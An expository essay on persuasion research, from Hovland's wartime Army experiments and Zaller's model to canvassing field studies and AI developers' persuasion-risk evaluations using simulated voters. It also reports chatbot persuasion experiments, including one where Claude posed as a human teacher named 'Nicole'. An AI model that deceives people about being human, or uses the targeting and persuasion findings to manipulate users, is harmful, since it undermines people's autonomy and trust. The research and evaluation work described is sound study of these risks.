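During the Second World War, the US Army required recruits to watch a series of films called *Why We Fight*. A team that included Carl Hovland tested the films' effects by comparing men who had seen them with men who hadn't. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the films greatly increased what the men knew, but had a smaller effect on their opinions and little or none on their motivation to fight.

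The team then asked whether a message should mention the other side's arguments. *The Effect of Presenting "One Side" versus "Both Sides" in Changing Opinions* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) describes an experiment from April 1945, when the Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic about how soon the war would end. The team prepared two radio programmes, both concluding that Japan would hold out for at least two years after victory in Europe. One ran fifteen minutes and gave only the reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army. The other added four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses.

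Eight platoons heard the first programme, eight heard the second and eight heard neither. The men thought the programmes were part of their weekly orientation hour, and they had answered the earlier questionnaire anonymously in what seemed to be a general survey. In all, 625 men completed both questionnaires. For each group, the researchers calculated the percentage of men who now expected a longer war than before, minus the percentage who expected a shorter one. They then subtracted the result for the men who had heard neither programme from the result for each of the other two groups.

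| Group | One side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| All who had expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| All who had expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Non-graduates, short war | 44% | 51% |
| Non-graduates, long war | 64% | −3% |
| High-school graduates, short war | 30% | 44% |
| High-school graduates, long war | 39% | 54% |

The programme with both sides did better among men who disagreed with its conclusion, and the one-sided programme did better among men who already agreed. There were about three doubters for every believer, so the averages nearly coincide:

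one side: 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 52 = 40

both sides: 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 23 ≈ 42

An assessor with only these averages would conclude that including the other side in a message makes no difference. But in a camp split evenly between doubters and believers, the one-sided programme would have had the larger effect, 44 against about 36 for the two-sided one.

In the lower rows of the table, the one-sided programme did better only among believers who hadn't finished high school. The programme with both sides did better in every other group, including believers with a diploma. The usual summary of this experiment, that one-sided messages suit people who agree with you, therefore depends on a single group. About half the men were non-graduates and a quarter were believers, so probably fewer than thirty men in that group heard each programme. Hovland and colleagues calculated that chance would produce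 so large a difference less than once in a hundred times, but they had also looked at several subgroups. They suggest that the American advantages may have been news to these men and so given them a new reason for optimism.

The programmes' effect also depended on what the men already knew. Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, although less than a week earlier Moscow had announced that it wouldn't renew its non-aggression pact with Tokyo. When the researchers asked what was missing, 23% of the men who heard both sides wrote that Russian help had been left out, compared with 13% of those who heard one side. Among doubters who counted on a great deal of Russian help, the programme with both sides had an advantage of only 7 points, compared with 16 among the other doubters. A programme that seems to cover everything is apparently less convincing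 to listeners who notice an omission.

Both programmes also reached the wrong conclusion, since Japan surrendered about three months after Germany. The most successful programme therefore misled the most soldiers, and the measured effect would not have shown that they were misled.

### Who is speaking

The Army studies found that men changed their opinions less if they thought a film was propaganda. This could mean that distrust of the source weakens a message, but suspicious people may also be harder to persuade of anything. To separate these explanations, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles and changed only the source named at the end. They attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered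 trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1% trusted. The three other topics also each had a trusted and a distrusted source.

Trust in the source affected the students' acceptance of an article but not their reception of it. They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

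Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% respectively. The Army team had seen something similar after a film and called it the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss attribute it to two processes. People gradually forget the content, which reduces the effect of any message, but they stop connecting the content with its source even faster. An article they had rejected because it came from *Pravda* then starts to seem like something they just happen to know.

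The sample was small, with only 61 students attending all three sessions. The effect of trust also varied by topic. On submarines, opinion moved by 36 points when the article was attributed to Oppenheimer and not at all when it was attributed to *Pravda*, while on the future of cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so it can't show whether trust increases a message's effect or distrust reduces it. The researchers also warned that they had a "captive audience". Outside the classroom, someone who distrusts *Pravda* probably won't read it, so they would have no message to remember four weeks later.

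### Zaller's model of reception and acceptance

Erie County voters differed in how much of the campaign reached them, and Yale students differed in how much they accepted of what they had read. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) combines the two in one model, which built on earlier work by the psychologist William McGuire. The basic equation is

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance | reception)

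where the vertical bar means "given". The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that the person receives it, multiplied by the chance that someone who has received it accepts it.

The chances of receiving and accepting a message both depend on political awareness, which Zaller measured mainly with factual questions about politics. Awareness raises reception because people who follow politics are more likely to come across a message and understand it. It lowers acceptance, at least for messages that conflict with existing loyalties, because people have to notice the conflict before they can resist. A Republican who doesn't know which party supports a tax bill may accept a Democratic argument for it. Wood and colleagues found much the same in the laboratory, where people who could recall more about an issue changed their views less.

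Invented numbers for three groups show what happens when awareness pushes the two chances in opposite directions.

| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance if received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Moderately aware people change their opinions most. The least aware would be easy to persuade, but the message seldom reaches them, and the most aware hear it and reject it.

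Forced exposure sets reception close to 1 for everybody. The chances of change then become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the least aware group, which moved least outside the laboratory, now moves most. If the groups are equally large, the average is about 0.37 in the experiment and 0.12 outside it. The experiment would overstate the overall effect by a factor of three and also point to the wrong group as the one most at risk. (Researchers have since used Zaller's distinction to estimate what it costs to persuade a voter with a chatbot.)

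Heavier advertising can also change the order of the groups. If saturation advertising raised reception in the low group from 0.1 to 0.5, that group's chance of change would be 0.30, the highest of the three unless the other groups' chances rose too. So a list of "vulnerable groups" drawn up during a campaign with little advertising may be useless in a heavily advertised one.

Zaller also thought that when an interviewer asks for an opinion, most people don't have a settled answer and put one together from whatever considerations come to mind. A recent message can therefore change someone's answer by making one consideration easier to recall, and the answer may change back when other considerations come to mind instead.

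The model's weakness is that surveys usually measure only the product of reception and acceptance. A 6% chance of change could mean that 10% of people received the message and 60% of those accepted it, or that 60% received it and 10% of those accepted it. The effect of a bigger campaign would be quite different in the two cases. Zaller generally had to infer the two rates from how opinion varied with awareness, because he didn't know which respondents had received a particular message.

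### Forty-nine campaign experiments

In door-to-door canvassing, the canvasser knows who opened the door, so researchers can study acceptance with much less doubt about reception. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies conducted with the canvassing organisation Working America. Seven of the nine were randomised, and the other two compared how voters' opinions changed over time.

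In the randomised studies of canvassing, voters first joined an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them and, once they had identified the voter at the door, gave either a persuasive talk or a placebo talk on an unrelated subject. In the persuasive talk, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then compared the candidates' records on it. Later surveys went only to people in both groups who had answered the door, so the studies compared only people whom a canvasser had met.

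Kalla and Broockman found that contact within two months of a general election had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. When they added their own studies, the estimated effect of personal contact, such as canvassing and phone calls, was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The objection that rival campaigns cancel each other out applies to Erie County but has little force here, because an opponent who didn't know which voters were in the treatment group couldn't have answered the message to them alone.

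Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result either, since the same organisation could persuade people in other circumstances. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, conversations in late August and early September raised support by about 6 points when measured straight away, but the effect was gone by election day. Similar conversations nearer the election had no effect even at first. In an earlier experiment, television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but that gain also vanished within a week.

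Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels and competing information. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. Months before a general election, many voters haven't yet heard the other side. By the last weeks, they know which candidate belongs to their party and remember most of the information they care about, so a canvasser has little to add. In this explanation, voters' receptivity depends on timing, which fits Zaller's idea that a message may bring a consideration to mind only for a while.

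The results give less reason to hope that analysts can find receptive groups in advance. Independents were no easier to persuade than other people. In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers that criticised the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Support for his opponent appeared to rise among Black voters and fall among white voters, which Working America hadn't predicted. It then removed many white voters from its list, and the later canvassing seems to have done better. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) reports that in one state this sort of targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

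They caution that such exceptions could be flukes, and the follow-up estimates come from the two studies without random assignment. Still, the exceptions show how a persuader might find a group with a high p without a theory of why it is high. The persuader needs only the money to run an experiment first and the time to act on the results.

### What "minimal effects" leaves out

All these experiments concern which candidate people choose, but campaigns can affect an election in other ways. Working America, for instance, raised turnout by about two percentage points in North Carolina. Critics of the minimal-effects tradition have been more interested in agenda-setting, the influence of the media on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in 1972, after a study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential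 campaign. The issues the news covered most were almost exactly the ones these voters ranked as most important.

That correlation could also arise because editors cover what their readers already care about. But Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later edited television news to include more stories on a particular problem, and people who watched it then rated that problem as more important. Such a shift could decide an election without changing anyone's opinion of either candidate's policies. A voter who prefers one party on crime and the other on health care may vote differently depending on which subject has been in the news.

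An experiment that randomises visits to individual homes can't detect such an effect, because the whole state sees the same news. Kalla and Broockman accept this, and their claim excludes anything a campaign achieves by changing a candidate's positions or the media's coverage.

Kalla and Broockman also accept that most of the experiments measured one additional contact, not a whole campaign. If each contact moved the vote by 0.2 points, twenty would add up to 4 points, enough to decide many elections, but their estimate for personal contact is far too imprecise to tell 0.2 from zero. That sum assumes that the effects accumulate and don't fade, and the Ohio and Texas results suggest that they do fade. Randomly assigning entire campaigns to different districts would be a better test, and Kalla and Broockman recommend it.

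A more political criticism comes from *Unseeing propaganda*, an essay on the history of the field, which argues that mainstream communication research came to neglect the structural problems of commercial media, partly because researchers wanted to appear neutral and quantitative. Ownership of radio stations, for example, is hard to randomise in an experiment. This neglect doesn't make the experiments wrong, but it may explain why there is much more evidence about single messages than about what people hear over twenty years.

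Opinion sometimes changes a great deal over such periods. Kalla and Broockman give the example of American attitudes to gay rights, and they think sustained advocacy and the replacement of older generations by younger ones can together produce large changes. A study that ends on election day would miss nearly all of this. Quicker changes can last too. In 2016 the same two researchers published an experiment in which canvassers talked with people in Miami for about ten minutes and encouraged them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still there three months later.

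## AI developers' safety tests and their simulated audiences

An AI company usually wants to find out quickly how persuasive a model is, before releasing it, whereas Kalla and Broockman could send canvassers to voters' doors and wait for election day. Some companies and the European Union have tried to define how much persuasive power would be dangerous. Tests of that power often use a simulated audience, which is a computer model, usually another language model, that stands in for human recipients.

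### How much persuasion is too much

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's plan for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI graded persuasion on a scale from "low" to "critical", alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. At the critical level, a model's output would be persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest.

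In the risk formula, p would then be close to 1 in every group, so nobody would need to know who the audience was. A passive-audience model would therefore become accurate at the critical level. That level is so high that a chatbot could talk 2% of people into handing over their savings, ruining 20,000 people for every million it reached, and still fall far below it.

OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among its risk categories in February 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released two months later, no longer includes persuasion and tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI explained that the framework now covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion doesn't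 meet the criteria.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other internal rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that much of the response has to come from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI, given how OpenAI itself had described the critical level of risk. Persuasion is also hard to include under the definition of severe harm, however much harm it does, because it works through the decisions of many people and few of the resulting deaths or losses could be traced to a particular model.

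Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a list of capabilities that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold for this capability if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it, so that severe harm could reasonably be expected. The threshold does not specify an audience. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments show how the company's researchers try to measure such a capability. Indian participants in these experiments responded so differently from British and American ones that the same model could fall below a numerical limit in one country and above it in another.

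Some of the same researchers had already described the audience in more detail. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, drew up a map of the conditions under which AI persuasion succeeds or does harm. One part covers the context of use, such as politics, medicine or companionship. The other covers the "predisposition of audience", under which they list

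- age
- mental health
- mental states such as loneliness
- knowledge of the subject
- timing
- poverty and other kinds of insecurity.

They argue that predisposition affects every mechanism of persuasion, from building rapport to personalising a message. Someone prone to anxiety, for example, may be easier to manipulate with exaggerated dangers.

Most of this evidence comes from psychology, neuroscience and business research on other kinds of messages, and El-Sayed and colleagues expect it to hold for language models too. Apart from timing, the listed factors are mostly kinds of vulnerability. They don't include the person's existing views on the issue, although El-Sayed and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper how a model could adapt its arguments to those views. A healthy, prosperous and well-educated adult would therefore appear to be at low risk, even if she already half believes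 a rumour that a chatbot is about to repeat.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. N is high for a large population, whereas for a single central banker N is one and h is enormous. A test on a thousand paid volunteers is weak evidence of whether a model could persuade the banker.

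The code also mentions personalised targeting, which assumes that people differ in what persuades them. It emphasises long conversations and people who can't tell they are being influenced, but it lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk. OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, promising to assess a risk very similar to the one it had removed from its own framework a few months earlier, persuasion.

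### Judged and actual persuasiveness

Asking people whether a message is persuasive costs much less than finding out whether it persuades them. In safety tests of its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored replies by the model and by Reddit users for persuasiveness. The raters hadn't written the posts, so the test couldn't show whether anybody changed their mind.

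Such ratings do not reliably predict which of two messages works better. In a 2018 review of more than a hundred pairs of messages, O'Keefe found that the message people judged more persuasive was the more effective one only slightly more often than chance.

An earlier meta-analysis by James Dillard and colleagues (2007) found a more encouraging result, a correlation of about 0.4 between judged and actual effectiveness, but a correlation like this can come from differences between people. Suppose a trusting reader gives two leaflets five out of five and is persuaded by both, while a sceptic gives both one out of five and is persuaded by neither. Ratings and attitude change then correlate perfectly, but the ratings don't show which leaflet is better. A developer needs that kind of information to compare two models.

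Raters may also confuse persuasion with agreement. A woman who rates her support for a ban on plastic tableware at 95 out of 100 will probably call a decent argument for the ban convincing, but it can raise her support by five points at most. An opponent might call the same argument weak and still raise his support from 10 to 25. When raters judge the effect on other people, they also have to guess, and they may rely on a popular theory, such as that statistics are always convincing.

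Software can make such theories explicit. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score English texts on 15 rhetorical dimensions, including evidence, politeness and urgency. Many of the scores depend on how often certain words or phrases occur:

score = 1 − e<sup>−0.5r</sup>

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. Two matches give 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so piling on more soon makes little difference. A text gets the same score whoever reads it. Gong and colleagues warn that the index can't tell whether a claim is true or an argument valid. They also distinguish collections of texts whose convincingness people judged from those in which researchers measured opinions before and after. This matters for anyone who trains a model on the data, because a model trained on judgements learns to predict judgements.

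### One language model as the voter

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models on both people and a simulated voter, so its results show how well the simulated voter stands in for people. For the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it recruited 8,913 people to discuss subjects such as nuclear energy and the use of AI in sentencing with an AI. Before and after a conversation of more than five turns, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI posed as a helpful assistant and argued against the person's starting view, trying to raise ratings of 5 or below and lower ratings of 6 or above. The laboratory counted any change in the intended direction, even one point, as a success.

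On this measure, nine models succeeded in 41.1% to 63.1% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, the most successful, also pushed about 15% of people the wrong way, while Qwen-2.5-72b, the least successful, did so with about 28%.

The design had no comparison group of people who talked about something else, so some of the successes may have been random changes in answers rather than persuasion. A person who answers 1 can't go any lower, and one who answers 2 on a whim may well say 4 a little later. Because the AI always argued away from the first answer, such changes would count as successes more often than as failures. Hovland's Army team avoided this problem by including a comparison group.

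The laboratory also reports average shifts of 1.83 to 2.36 points, which probably exclude the failed conversations. If the 1.83 average for Qwen included them, the successful conversations would have had to gain more than five points each, and individual shifts would have varied about twice as much as the laboratory reports.

In a second set of tests, OpenAI's o4-mini played the voter. In one, the researchers reused the nine topics and drew the voter's starting ratings from the human participants' ratings. In the other, o4-mini had to support or oppose ballot measures, such as a change to commercial property taxes. In this test, the researchers treated its initial opinion as constant because the voter was always the same model. This makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the persuaders. But with only one voter, there are no groups of voters to distinguish, so p can depend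 only on the message and the topic.

The nine topics allow a direct comparison, since the same nine models tried to persuade both people and o4-mini.

| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
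| Llama-3.1-405b | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-small-3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 41.1% | 49.1% |

On average, the models succeeded with about half of the people and three-quarters of the simulated voters. The researchers concluded that language models can't directly stand in for people in risk assessments, but they saw a similar trend in the two columns and hoped that correcting for the deviations might make simulation usable. The columns agree at the top and bottom of the table, but GPT-4o came second with the simulated voters and second to last with people, while o4-mini did almost the reverse. The rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.5, and subtracting a constant 25 points from the simulated voters' scores wouldn't change any rank.

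The choice of audience also affected how the laboratory rated the models. The laboratory set an early-warning "yellow line" at a 60% success rate and placed most models in the yellow zone because of their "effective influence on humans". In tests with people, however, only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the line. Most of the others crossed it only when the voter was the AI model o4-mini.

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that ten newer models reversed a simulated voter's attitude at success rates of 82.2% to 98.8%. A fixed language model played the voter and no person took part in these conversations, so the figures don't show how often the models would change a person's opinion. The human results in that edition are a summary of those from 2025.

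The newer models may also be better at persuading people, but these figures can't establish that. The models' ranking also depends on the measure. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes but the highest at changing votes, 94.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first at reversing attitudes, with 98.8%, and had a 77.4% success rate at changing votes.

The researchers attribute the high rates partly to the target. Developers train language models to please users, which makes the models compliant, and usually give them the single personality of a helpful assistant. To reduce this compliance, the team trained two smaller models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, to which GPT-4o had added reasoning about how people resist persuasion. The same persuaders then shifted these models' opinions by about 60% and 49% less than before. Such training may be a useful defence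 for AI agents that deal with other agents. The result also shows that a developer can more than halve a persuasion score by changing only the simulated audience.

### Estimating receptivity from past responses

Instead of simulating a typical person, researchers can estimate how each real person tends to respond. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, borrowed a method from educational testing. There, researchers use students' answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the "student" is a member of the audience and the "question" is a message together with its speaker. The fuller version of their model is

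P(message j persuades person i) = σ(α<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The person's position is α<sub>i</sub>, β<sub>j</sub> is how hard the message is for anyone to accept, and φ<sub>j</sub> is how much the response depends on who is listening.

In one example, two people have α = 1 and α = −1, and two messages both have β = 0.5. A partisan message with φ = 2 has a σ(1.5) = 0.82 chance of success with the first person and a σ(−2.5) = 0.08 chance with the second. A neutral message with φ = 0 has a σ(−0.5) = 0.38 chance with either person. If the two types are equally common, the partisan message does better on average, at 0.45 to 0.38. If four-fifths of the audience is of the second type, the partisan message's average falls to 0.22 and the neutral message does better. A passive-audience model is the special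 case in which φ is zero for every message.

Kornilova and colleagues applied this approach to *New York Times* editorials, online debates and emails from advocacy groups. The emails, from 328 organisations to 63,795 recipients, asked people to take actions such as contacting their legislator. A recipient's past response rate alone predicted with 71.0% accuracy whether they would act, and the best version of the model reached 78.1%. In the debates, where guessing would be right half the time, using the text of the arguments raised accuracy to 58.1%. Using the speaker's declared positions on issues and the rhetorical style, without the text, gave 62.6%.

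These gains are modest, but in the debates the estimates of α clearly separated liberals from conservatives, even though the model's inputs did not include the voters' politics. In effect, the model recovered part of their prior beliefs from their votes.

The method needs many responses from each person, at least ten debates or fifteen emails, so it covers only people who participate often. It also gives each person the same value of α across all topics and dates. Because it doesn't separate the speaker from the message, it can't show whether a reader rejected an argument or the person making it.

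### Trust and prior belief in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, can represent source trust and prior belief separately. Suppose a source may be either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts a certain claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An unreliable source always asserts it. Write b for the listener's prior belief in the claim and t for trust, meaning the probability the listener gives to the source being reliable. Then

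P(assertion | true) = 0.8t + (1 − t)

P(assertion | false) = 0.2t + (1 − t)

and, after hearing the assertion,

new belief = b × P(assertion | true) / [b × P(assertion | true) + (1 − b) × P(assertion | false)].

With b = 0.20 and t = 0.9, the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.28, and the new belief is 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.224), or about 0.42.

| Prior belief | Trust | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
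| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

The same sentence raises belief by 22 percentage points in one listener, 2 in a second who distrusts the source, and 4 in a third who trusts the source but found the claim far-fetched. The third listener's odds on the claim nearly tripled, as the first listener's did, but her belief rose by fewer points because she started from very low odds. An experimenter might wrongly call her stubborn.

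The claim also lowers each listener's trust, meaning the probability she gives to the source being reliable, because unreliable sources are more likely to make unlikely claims. Trust falls from 0.9 to 0.74 for the listener who began at 0.20, and to 0.66 for the one who began at 0.02. If the source then makes a claim on a new subject that the second listener thinks has a 0.20 chance of being true, her belief rises only to 0.31, instead of the 0.42 it would have reached if her trust were still 0.9. A chatbot that opens with something outlandish would therefore be less persuasive later, at least with a listener who reasons this way and assumes that a source is equally reliable on every subject.

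In this example, an assertion can never make anyone believe a claim less, yet between 15% and 28% of the people in the Shanghai experiment moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Random changes may explain part of this. To explain the rest, the model would have to include a third kind of source, one that prefers falsehoods. If a source asserts the claim with probability 0.2 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false, and the listener is sure of this, hearing the assertion lowers the listener's belief in the claim from 0.20 to about 0.06. The example also leaves out motivation, since the listener has no reason to want the claim to be true or false.

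### PersuasionTrace

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated target on similar principles and compared it with people. They call the whole system PersuasionTrace. To collect the human data, they had GPT-5 hold one conversation with each of 255 Americans recruited online, usually arguing against the person's starting view. After each GPT-5 message, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid." Unlike the Shanghai experiment, this one had a control group, whose members rated a statement while chatting about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

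The repeated reports showed two patterns that a single before-and-after comparison would miss. One group of 44 people hardly moved, with an average change of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 people moved by 0.44 on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

The simulated target is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked so that a change in one alters the probability of the others. Someone who comes to think that short videos reduce attention spans, for instance, should also become more inclined to think that social media make people stupid. Moore and colleagues used networks for 27 statements, each with three or four supporting beliefs on average. After every message from the persuader, the simulator goes through the same steps:

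1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It marks which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction, and how far the claim appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program treats each claim as a small piece of evidence and raises or lowers the probabilities in the network. The size of the push depends on the claim's relevance and on whether the target is of a type that responds to logic, emotion or authority.
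3. A language model writes the target's reply from the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

For comparison, the team also tested a plain language model as the target, and another that had the network described in its instructions but didn't calculate with it.

The Bayesian target seemed about as human-like as real participants, scoring 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness against their 80.0. The plain language model scored 64.7, and the one with the network in its instructions scored 64.2. But GPT-5.4 assigned these scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind along with the belief reports, and its judgements of how people change their minds may be as unreliable as a rater's judgements of what persuades them.

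A stricter test measured how well each simulator predicted particular people's final beliefs. For one statement, 76 participants also reported their supporting beliefs, and the researchers started each simulator from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target, 0.145 for both language models, and 0.151 when the researchers used another participant with similar starting beliefs as the prediction. The Bayesian target's advantage was so small that Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

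All three simulators predicted people's final beliefs slightly better than other people's final beliefs did, but this may mean very little. If people who start with the same beliefs end up with very different ones, a guess near the middle will usually be closer to any one person's belief than the belief of a second person picked at random. A simulator could therefore do well on this test without resembling any individual.

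The differences were clearest when the persuader was bad. The researchers had a trivial program repeat one sentence each turn, stating that the proposition was true or that it was false. This repetition moved the Bayesian target 0.069 less than GPT-5's arguments did, and the plain language model 0.076 more. In one conversation about internet censorship, four turns of GPT-5's arguments shifted the plain model by 0.003, while the repeated sentence shifted it by 0.89.

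The comparison did not test the repetitive program on people, so the conclusion that the Bayesian target is more realistic depends on the assumption that people would mostly ignore the program. That assumption is plausible for this design, though psychologists have found that repetition can make a statement seem somewhat truer.

The plain model's shifts also depended more on which side the persuader took. For each statement, the researchers compared an argument in favour with a matching argument against. The resulting shifts differed on average by 0.077 for the Bayesian target, 0.154 for the plain language model, and 0.236 for the third simulator, which had the network in its instructions. In one pair of conversations, GPT-5 raised that simulator's support for restoring felons' right to vote from 0.01 to 0.93, but when the simulator started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, its support didn't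 change. A test with such a target would partly measure which side the persuader argued.

A developer who ranked persuaders with these simulators would get a different ranking from each. Moore and colleagues tested five advanced language models and the repetitive program, with 405 conversations for every pairing of persuader and target. The repetitive program came last of the six with the Bayesian target, second with the plain language model and first with the model that had the network in its instructions. If a company trained a chatbot to persuade that last target, the chatbot might learn to repeat itself and be rated extremely dangerous, even though it would bore real people. Conversely, a simulator that responds only to evidence could underrate a chatbot that wins people over by flattery.

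The Bayesian target requires someone to build a network for every statement, and people may differ in which beliefs they connect. It can respond to a claim that appeals to authority, but Moore and colleagues didn't try to model the trust that develops in a relationship, or the threat people feel when an argument challenges who they are. The target therefore can't represent a person who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year.

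## The cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot

Simulated voters can't leave the chat, and people in paid experiments seldom do. A real campaign would first have to spend money to get voters to open the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Joshua Kalla had previously co-written the review of 49 campaign experiments that found almost no effect on which candidate people chose.

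The team took Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and turned it into a price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person / effect on a person exposed

If exposure costs $2 a person and raises support by 4 percentage points, then 100 exposures cost $200 and produce four extra supporters, or $50 per extra supporter. The estimate of the effect comes from two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, and the estimate of the cost of exposure comes from small recruitment trials.

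A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who agrees with a statement about policy. Chen and colleagues sometimes write of the cost per vote, but they didn't observe anyone voting, and Kalla's earlier work gives reason to doubt that changing someone's opinion on one policy changes which candidate they vote for.

### Chatbots compared with videos

In December 2024 the team recruited 5,150 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The aim was to win support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college tuition that states charge their own residents. One group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. Two other groups chatted with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself to one group as an AI and to the other as Nicole,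 a teacher in El Paso. A fourth group watched an unrelated video.

To give both methods a good chance, the researchers chose the teacher's video, which had been very persuasive in an earlier experiment, and based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for canvassers. The chatbot had to use simple language, keep each reply under 60 words, ask questions, name the person's emotions and try something else if an argument failed. When one participant said students should follow the legal channels first, the chatbot replied that they would need an employer to sponsor them for specialised skills, which they couldn't get without going to college. In a typical conversation the participant wrote about 100 words and the chatbot about 260.

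| Effect compared with the unrelated video | Chatbot | Teacher's video |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three questions, at once (five-point scale) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Average of three questions, after five weeks | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Support for in-state tuition, at once (percentage points) | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| Support for in-state tuition, after five weeks | 6.9 | 7.0 |

None of the differences between the chatbot and the video came close to statistical significance. About a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey, but the share was similar in all four groups. Nicole and the self-declared AI were equally persuasive.

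Most political advertisements are much shorter than three minutes, so in March 2025 the team ran a second experiment with 5,267 people, a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered three policies and included a conservative position, opposition to a $15 minimum wage. The table shows the immediate effects in percentage points.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
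|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Letting transgender people use the restroom of the gender they live as | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

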